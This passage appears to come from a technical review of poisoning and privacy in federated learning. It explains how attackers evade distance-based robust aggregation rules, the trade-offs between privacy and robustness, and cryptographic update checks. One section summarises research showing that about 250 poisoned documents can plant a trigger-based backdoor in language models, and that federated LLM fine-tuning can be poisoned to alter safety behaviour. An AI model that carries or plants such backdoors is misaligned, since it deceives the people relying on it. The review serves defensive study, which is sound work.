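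Rules based on distance fail because they limit how far an update can move the model but not in which direction. Attackers can therefore reach their goal through many small steps that the rules accept. A stricter limit slows attackers down but also slows learning from honest participants.

In the preprint's experiments, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) attacked three distance-based rules: MultiKrum, a version of centred clipping and a limit on the length of updates.

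- In a diabetes task with ten participants, two of them malicious, the honest participants' models had an error rate of 32% under all three rules. They had learned to predict "no diabetes" for everybody.
- In a driving task with 11 cars, one of them malicious, the error in the steering angle was about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study of the task. Under two of the rules, the model always steered straight ahead.

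They also studied two rules that test updates on a participant's own data. Even when the participant held a representative tenth of a digit data set, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under one rule and 36.9% under the other.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The best error rate in the original diabetes study was also 32%, so this measure hardly separates a useful model from one that never detects the disease. The driving models trained for 300 epochs instead of the original 3,000, which may explain part of their higher error. Every participant in the test of harmful updates was honest, so many of those updates were presumably only slightly harmful and hard to classify. Raynal and Troncoso expect a deliberate attacker to get past the checks more often.

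The argument about testing also seems too strong, because it rests on the premise that checking an update is as hard as learning the task. Checking a model takes much less data than training one. About 400 representative records are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within five percentage points, though that may be far too few to train on. A small, secret test set could therefore catch an attack that ruins the model's overall accuracy, but it would probably miss one that affects only rare kinds of patients.

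The best reply from designers of robust rules is that they promise to limit the damage from malicious updates, not to identify every one. The limit gets tighter as the malicious share and the heterogeneity fall. Raynal and Troncoso's theorem shows that distance-based rules cannot detect malicious updates perfectly, but it does not contradict such a limit. Raynal and Troncoso also did not test nearest-neighbour mixing.

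Participants can also collaborate less. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) study a system in which each participant has its own model, between one trained alone and one trained with everybody. They work out how far to scale down collaboration given the heterogeneity and the share of attackers to tolerate, and they show that full collaboration is sometimes strictly worse. Collaborating less protects the unusual hospital from a model that ignores its patients, but the hospital then relies more on its own few records. Raynal and Troncoso's main point therefore still holds, that a participant that wants to learn a lot from strangers has to accept some risk from them. For medical diagnosis, a robust rule alone is not enough to make that risk acceptable.

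### How real is the threat?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that poisoning poses little danger to production systems because attackers control very few of the participants. This is plausible for a keyboard app. An attacker needs a thousand phones to control 0.1% of a million, and the floor is then only about a thousandth of *G*². The argument is much less reassuring for a group of ten hospitals, where one compromised member makes up 10% of the participants.

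A 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Larger models were trained on more text, so the poisoned share was smaller, but the attack still worked. This is likely because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the backdoor. The finding casts doubt on judging the risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned.

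The model was trained on one central data set that included the poisoned documents, not collaboratively, and no robust rule limited their influence. In federated learning, the server combines the attacker's update with many others, which could weaken a backdoor. But a single participant can easily hold 250 documents, and an update computed from mostly normal data may not stand out.

Fine-tuning language models on instructions and answers looks especially vulnerable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often collect such data from crowdworkers or open communities and struggle to vet them, so attackers can slip in examples that change a model's safety behaviour. In federated fine-tuning, the server cannot vet the data because it never sees them. Researchers are already designing attacks for this setting, as in *Graph Representation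 Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026). Neither the 2022 argument nor the 250-document result shows how many malicious participants such an attack needs.

The guarantees of robust rules offer limited protection against backdoors because they bound the average loss on honest data. A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes that loss, so a model can meet the bound and still contain one. Karimireddy and colleagues treated backdoors as a separate, open problem in 2020.

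## Getting privacy and robustness at the same time

The methods for privacy and the methods for robustness get in each other's way, for two reasons.

Robust rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the earlier example, three hospitals held the values 3, 5 and 9 and sent the masked values 60, 27 and 30. The median of the masked values is 30, which is unrelated to the true median of 5. In *SAFEFL*, Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) give this conflict as the main reason few systems are designed to stop both kinds of attack.

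If the server does see the updates and participants add noise to protect their privacy, the noise makes malicious updates harder to detect. Suppose honest updates have a length of about 1, and each participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters. The noise then has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, so two honest updates end up about 14 apart, almost entirely because of the noise. A malicious update with no noise is only about 10 away from every honest update, even if it points in the opposite direction. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, would therefore choose the malicious one.

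### If the server may pry

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much error is unavoidable in this situation. Their server is semi-honest, so everything a participant sends must satisfy record-level DP. Each of the *n* participants holds *m* records, *f* participants are malicious, and the model has *d* parameters. Leaving out logarithms, the trained model's loss on the honest data exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the order of

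*d*/(ε²*nm*²) + (*f*/*n*) · 1/(ε²*m*²) + (*f*/*n*)*G*².

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. It grows with the number of parameters and falls as participants and records are added. The last term is the error floor set by heterogeneity, which remains even without privacy.

The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy with robustness. It is the same kind of floor, but it comes from the privacy noise, because attackers can hide in the spread that noise creates just as they can hide in real differences between hospitals. It equals *f*/*d* times the first term, so with two attackers and a million parameters it is two millionths of the error from privacy. In theory, then, combining the two in a large model adds almost no error beyond what privacy and robustness each add separately.

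How close the error gets to the lower bound depends on the aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise median, the known guarantee has an extra factor of *d* in the middle term, which makes that term *f* times the error from privacy alone. To avoid this, Allouah and colleagues designed a rule called SMEA. It measures how much each possible group of *n* − *f* updates spreads in its widest direction, then averages the group with the smallest spread. Privacy noise points in many directions, so it adds less to the spread in the widest direction than to the total distance between updates. For strongly convex problems, whose loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the error with SMEA matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

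The number of groups grows quickly, though. Ten hospitals with two attackers give 45 groups, but 100 participants with ten attackers give 17 trillion. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023, later revised) reports that the experiments used seven participants and a model with 69 parameters. SMEA's stated running time also grows with *d*³, but a small federation can avoid the cubic growth by computing the spread of eight updates from an 8 × 8 table of their inner products.

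The lower bound covers only a narrow range of epsilon, up to 1/(4√(2*n* ln(*m* + 1))). For ten hospitals with 300 records each, that limit is 0.023, while ELSA's invoice competition used values from 1 to 8. The restriction comes from the privacy term, and the proof for the middle term alone allows any epsilon below 1. SMEA's guarantee holds at ordinary privacy levels, but there is no proof that other methods can't do much better at those levels.

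With a trusted server, privacy and robustness can reinforce each other instead of conflicting, as in the 2022 results by Georgiev, Hopkins and others that Allouah and colleagues cite. The server can run the robust rule on clean updates and add noise afterwards. A good robust rule's output changes little when one input changes, so a little noise is enough to hide that input. DP in turn limits how much a few malicious inputs can affect the result. If nobody trusts the server, participants have to add noise before sending their updates, and the robust rule has to work on the noisy versions.

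### If participants trust the server

Xiang and colleagues settled much of the trusted-server case for participant-level privacy and heterogeneous data. They proved that the squared length of the average honest gradient is at least of order

(*f*/*n*)*G*² + (1 + *f*/*n*) · *dG*² ln(1/δ) / (ε²(*n* − *f*)²).

The number of records does not appear in the formula because, in the worst case, all of a participant's records are identical. Apart from leaving fewer honest participants to hide among, attackers increase the privacy term by less than half, since *f*/*n* is below one half.

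Their algorithm reaches the bound for strongly convex problems, up to constants and a factor for how unevenly the loss curves. Each round works like this:

1. Each participant clips its gradient and adds it to its running average (momentum).
2. The server blends each participant's average *mᵢ* with the previous round's published result *R*, giving β*R* + (1 − β)*mᵢ*.
3. The server takes the trimmed mean of these blends, adds Gaussian noise and updates the model.

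The blending in step 2 is a second momentum step, added for privacy. *R* is public and the same for everyone, so a participant can affect only the remaining share of the blend. With β = 0.9, changing one participant's data moves the result a tenth as far, so a tenth of the noise is enough to hide the change. Without this step, the error from noise in the paper's analysis keeps growing with the number of rounds.

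Xiang and colleagues tested the algorithm on images of digits and clothing with 1,000 participants, 250 of them malicious. Each participant held images from only two of the ten classes. Under DP, the trimmed mean did best against four attacks. Only the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave useful accuracy within their framework. They are also the only rules they tested for which one participant's influence shrinks as the group grows. The median lacks this property, so it needs far more noise. For neural networks like the ones they trained, there is still a gap between the theoretical lower bound and the algorithm's guarantee.

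As a practical example of the bound, we can use a million parameters, ε just under 1, δ = 0.000001 and a tenth of the participants malicious. The formula leaves out constants, so it gives only rough sizes.

| Participants | Privacy term | Heterogeneity floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 *G*² | 0.1 *G*² |
| 14,000 | 0.1 *G*² | 0.1 *G*² |
| 100,000 | 0.002 *G*² | 0.1 *G*² |

A keyboard app with 100,000 phones can have participant-level privacy with little added error, so its remaining problem is attackers. With 1,000 participants, the problem is privacy, and a better robust rule would hardly help. A federation of 100 hospitals could reduce the privacy term to the floor only if its model had about 50 parameters.

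Hospitals should therefore consider whether they need to hide a whole hospital's participation. If the aim is to protect patients, the privacy guarantee can apply to each patient instead, and the noise then falls as hospitals add patients. For ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each, SMEA's privacy term is about 0.014 at the same ε and δ, with gradients of length at most 1. With 300 patients each, it is about 15, which is far too large to be useful. So for a network of hospitals studying a rare disease, neither kind of privacy is practical unless the network trains very few parameters or accepts a weaker guarantee.

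### Correlated noise and weaker assumptions

In 2025, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan proposed CAFCOR, an intermediate method that does not need a trusted server. Each pair of participants generates noise from a shared secret source of randomness. One adds this noise to its update and the other subtracts it, and everyone also adds a little noise of their own. The shared noise resembles the masks in secure aggregation, but its size is limited, so the server can still run a robust rule on individual updates. Most of the noise shared between honest participants then cancels in the average. The server must not learn the secrets that honest pairs share.

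In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, CAFCOR's guarantee for large models also falls between those of the trusted-server algorithm and local DP. With 1,000 participants, 100 of them malicious, the trusted-server algorithm guarantees an error about 1.1 times the error from noise with a trusted server and no attackers. The figure is about 100 times for CAFCOR and about 1,000 times for local DP. CAFCOR's robust rule is also slow, with computing time that grows with *d*³. In the experiments, it did well without DP but fell behind the trimmed mean with DP, partly as expected, because the trimmed mean had a trusted server.

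The guarantees for SMEA and for the trusted-server algorithm both assume that gradients are never longer than the clipping threshold, so clipping never changes them. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, published in March 2026, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues point out that gradients are unbounded even for simple quadratic losses. Their algorithm doesn't require bounded gradients, a clean data set on the server, strong convexity, or the participants' momentum to follow the same distribution. It still requires gradients that change smoothly and batch noise that is rarely extreme.

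Such assumptions can badly distort a result. Islamov and colleagues note that the error bound claimed for an earlier method, DP-BREM, is lower than is provably possible because it was derived by treating the participants' momentum as identically distributed. Their own tests used small networks on images of digits, so progress so far is mostly theoretical.

### Checking updates that nobody can read

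Cryptography can remove the first conflict by letting servers compute on updates they cannot read. The simplest check limits each update's length. In a 2023 protocol by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, each participant splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly compute the hidden update's length and drop the update if it is too long. This protocol is also called ELSA but has no link to the research network. One honest server is enough to keep the updates private, although a malicious server can still falsify the result. Protecting privacy against a malicious server adds 7–25% to the running time. Limiting an update's length does not restrict its direction, and Raynal and Troncoso exploited this weakness.

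*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) checks the direction of updates as well. The server computes its own update from a small clean data set of perhaps 200 examples, and learns only how closely each hidden update points the same way. Updates that point away from the server's get no weight. With 30% of participants sending random updates, accuracy on a standard image task was 0.69, compared with 0.13 for plain averaging. But the weights depend on the clean data, so if those data contain only adults, the children's hospital from the earlier example may get little weight.

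Running a full robust rule on hidden updates takes longer. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency* describes a trimmed mean computed entirely under encryption. With nine participants and 713,000 parameters, one aggregation took over two minutes, 110 times as long as plain averaging under encryption.

The communication and running time depend largely on how many of the servers the participants trust. Gehlhar and colleagues ran 50 rounds of a direction-based robust rule with three servers and a simple model. Protecting against two malicious servers took 57 terabytes of communication and nearly 18 hours, while protecting against only one took 63 gigabytes and half an hour. In the first case, the robust rule needed about 16 times the communication and 3.6 times the running time of plain averaging.

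*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by decrypting some intermediate results. Participants multiply their encrypted updates by a random positive number that nobody knows. The servers compute the differences or distances between updates under encryption and decrypt only the scaled results. Scaling keeps these results in the same order, so the servers can sort them as ordinary numbers and run Krum or the trimmed mean. At least one server must be honest.

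*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed server with a committee that the participants select at random. The committee members jointly compute the robust rule, and the committee is large enough that it almost certainly has an honest majority. This fits the ELSA agenda's goal of more equal arrangements.

| Protocol | What it checks | Whom participants trust | Reported cost per round |
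|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA (the protocol) | Length | One of two servers | 38 s and 258 MB per participant (500,000 parameters, 200 participants) |
| Mai and colleagues | Direction and length | The server's clean data, and enough honest participants | 82.5 MB per participant (1.6 million parameters) |
| Kasyap and colleagues | Krum, trimmed mean and others | At least one server | 5.9 GB for the trimmed mean, 26 GB for Krum (100,000 parameters, 200 participants) |
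| Franzese and colleagues | Several robust rules | An honest majority on the committee | 46 s of processor time (100,000 parameters, 1,000 participants) |

The figures for the ELSA protocol come from Kasyap and colleagues, who used a simple size limit for that comparison. With the same limit, PRoVeFL took 0.7 seconds and 20 MB per participant.

When PRoVeFL uses Krum, the result is one participant's update, so everyone who receives the result sees that update, even if the protocol hides the others. The proof that the servers computed correctly is a more serious worry. For this proof, each participant publishes *g*^*u* for every number *u* in its update, where *g* is public. If *u* is rounded to four bytes, it has only about four billion possible values, and an attacker could try them all to find the one that matches. Unless an implementation adds secret randomness to the published values,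 they seem to reveal what the encryption hides.

All of these protocols still need DP to protect the finished model. Mai and colleagues leave adding it to future work and warn that limiting what the similarity scores reveal may reduce accuracy. Protected hardware like that in Google's Gboard system could in principle also run a robust rule, since a program inside it can inspect updates that the operator cannot see.

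### One measured trade-off

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, measured the two protections separately and together. The task imitates fraud detection and clinical risk scoring at 20 institutions. Five of them are malicious and multiply their honest update by −2 before sending it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds the rarer class without raising false alarms.

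| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Attack, DP only | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean only | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean and DP | 0.651 | 0.119 |

Adding differential privacy to the robust system cut its F1 score by more than two thirds. The resulting accuracy was below the roughly 70% that a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

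This experiment also gave no meaningful privacy against the server, since ε is about 940 by the zCDP conversion used earlier. Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9 for these settings, but it assumes that one institution in 20 takes part in each round, when all of them do. Meaningful privacy would need far more noise, and Nayak found that the advantage of the robust rule shrinks as noise increases.

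The study is also limited because it used synthetic data and tested only one type of attack. No run used DP without an attack, so the study cannot show how much of the loss comes from noise alone and how much from noise interfering with the trimmed mean.

### Should builders settle for a compromise?

The position paper *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency* argues that no system can be robust, private for each user and efficient all at once against the strongest adversaries. It recommends that designers prioritise two of these and state exactly how far they relax the third. It places hospital federations among the systems that favour privacy and efficiency, and cites experiments in which poisoning 10% of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance.

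The most useful part is the proposal to report these measures together: ε and δ with the success rate of membership inference, the share of malicious participants with the damage they do, and the added time, added communication and lost accuracy. Developers should also state whom they trust, how far attackers may collude and which failures they accept. Reporting all this would have exposed the problem with epsilon in the banking and healthcare study fairly quickly.

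The claim of impossibility is too strong, however. The lower bounds prove that some error is unavoidable, but that error can be small with enough participants or records. Nobody has proved that efficiency must also fall. The paper's evidence is largely that particular algorithms are slow, which can quickly become outdated. The computation SMEA needs grows exponentially with the number of attackers, but CAFCOR's rule removed that growth. With a trusted server, an ordinary trimmed mean comes close to the best possible result for strongly convex problems.

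A stated compromise also needs a guarantee. Suppose a developer promises that accuracy will fall by at most 10 points if 1% of participants are malicious. If that figure comes only from tests, it covers only the attacks the developer tried, and a real attacker can read the promise and design a different attack. A proof for a weaker adversary is more useful, if its assumptions about that adversary fit the deployment. Ten hospitals with contracts and audited systems may reasonably assume that at most one of them is compromised, but the developer of an app that anyone can install has no such basis for limiting the number of attackers.
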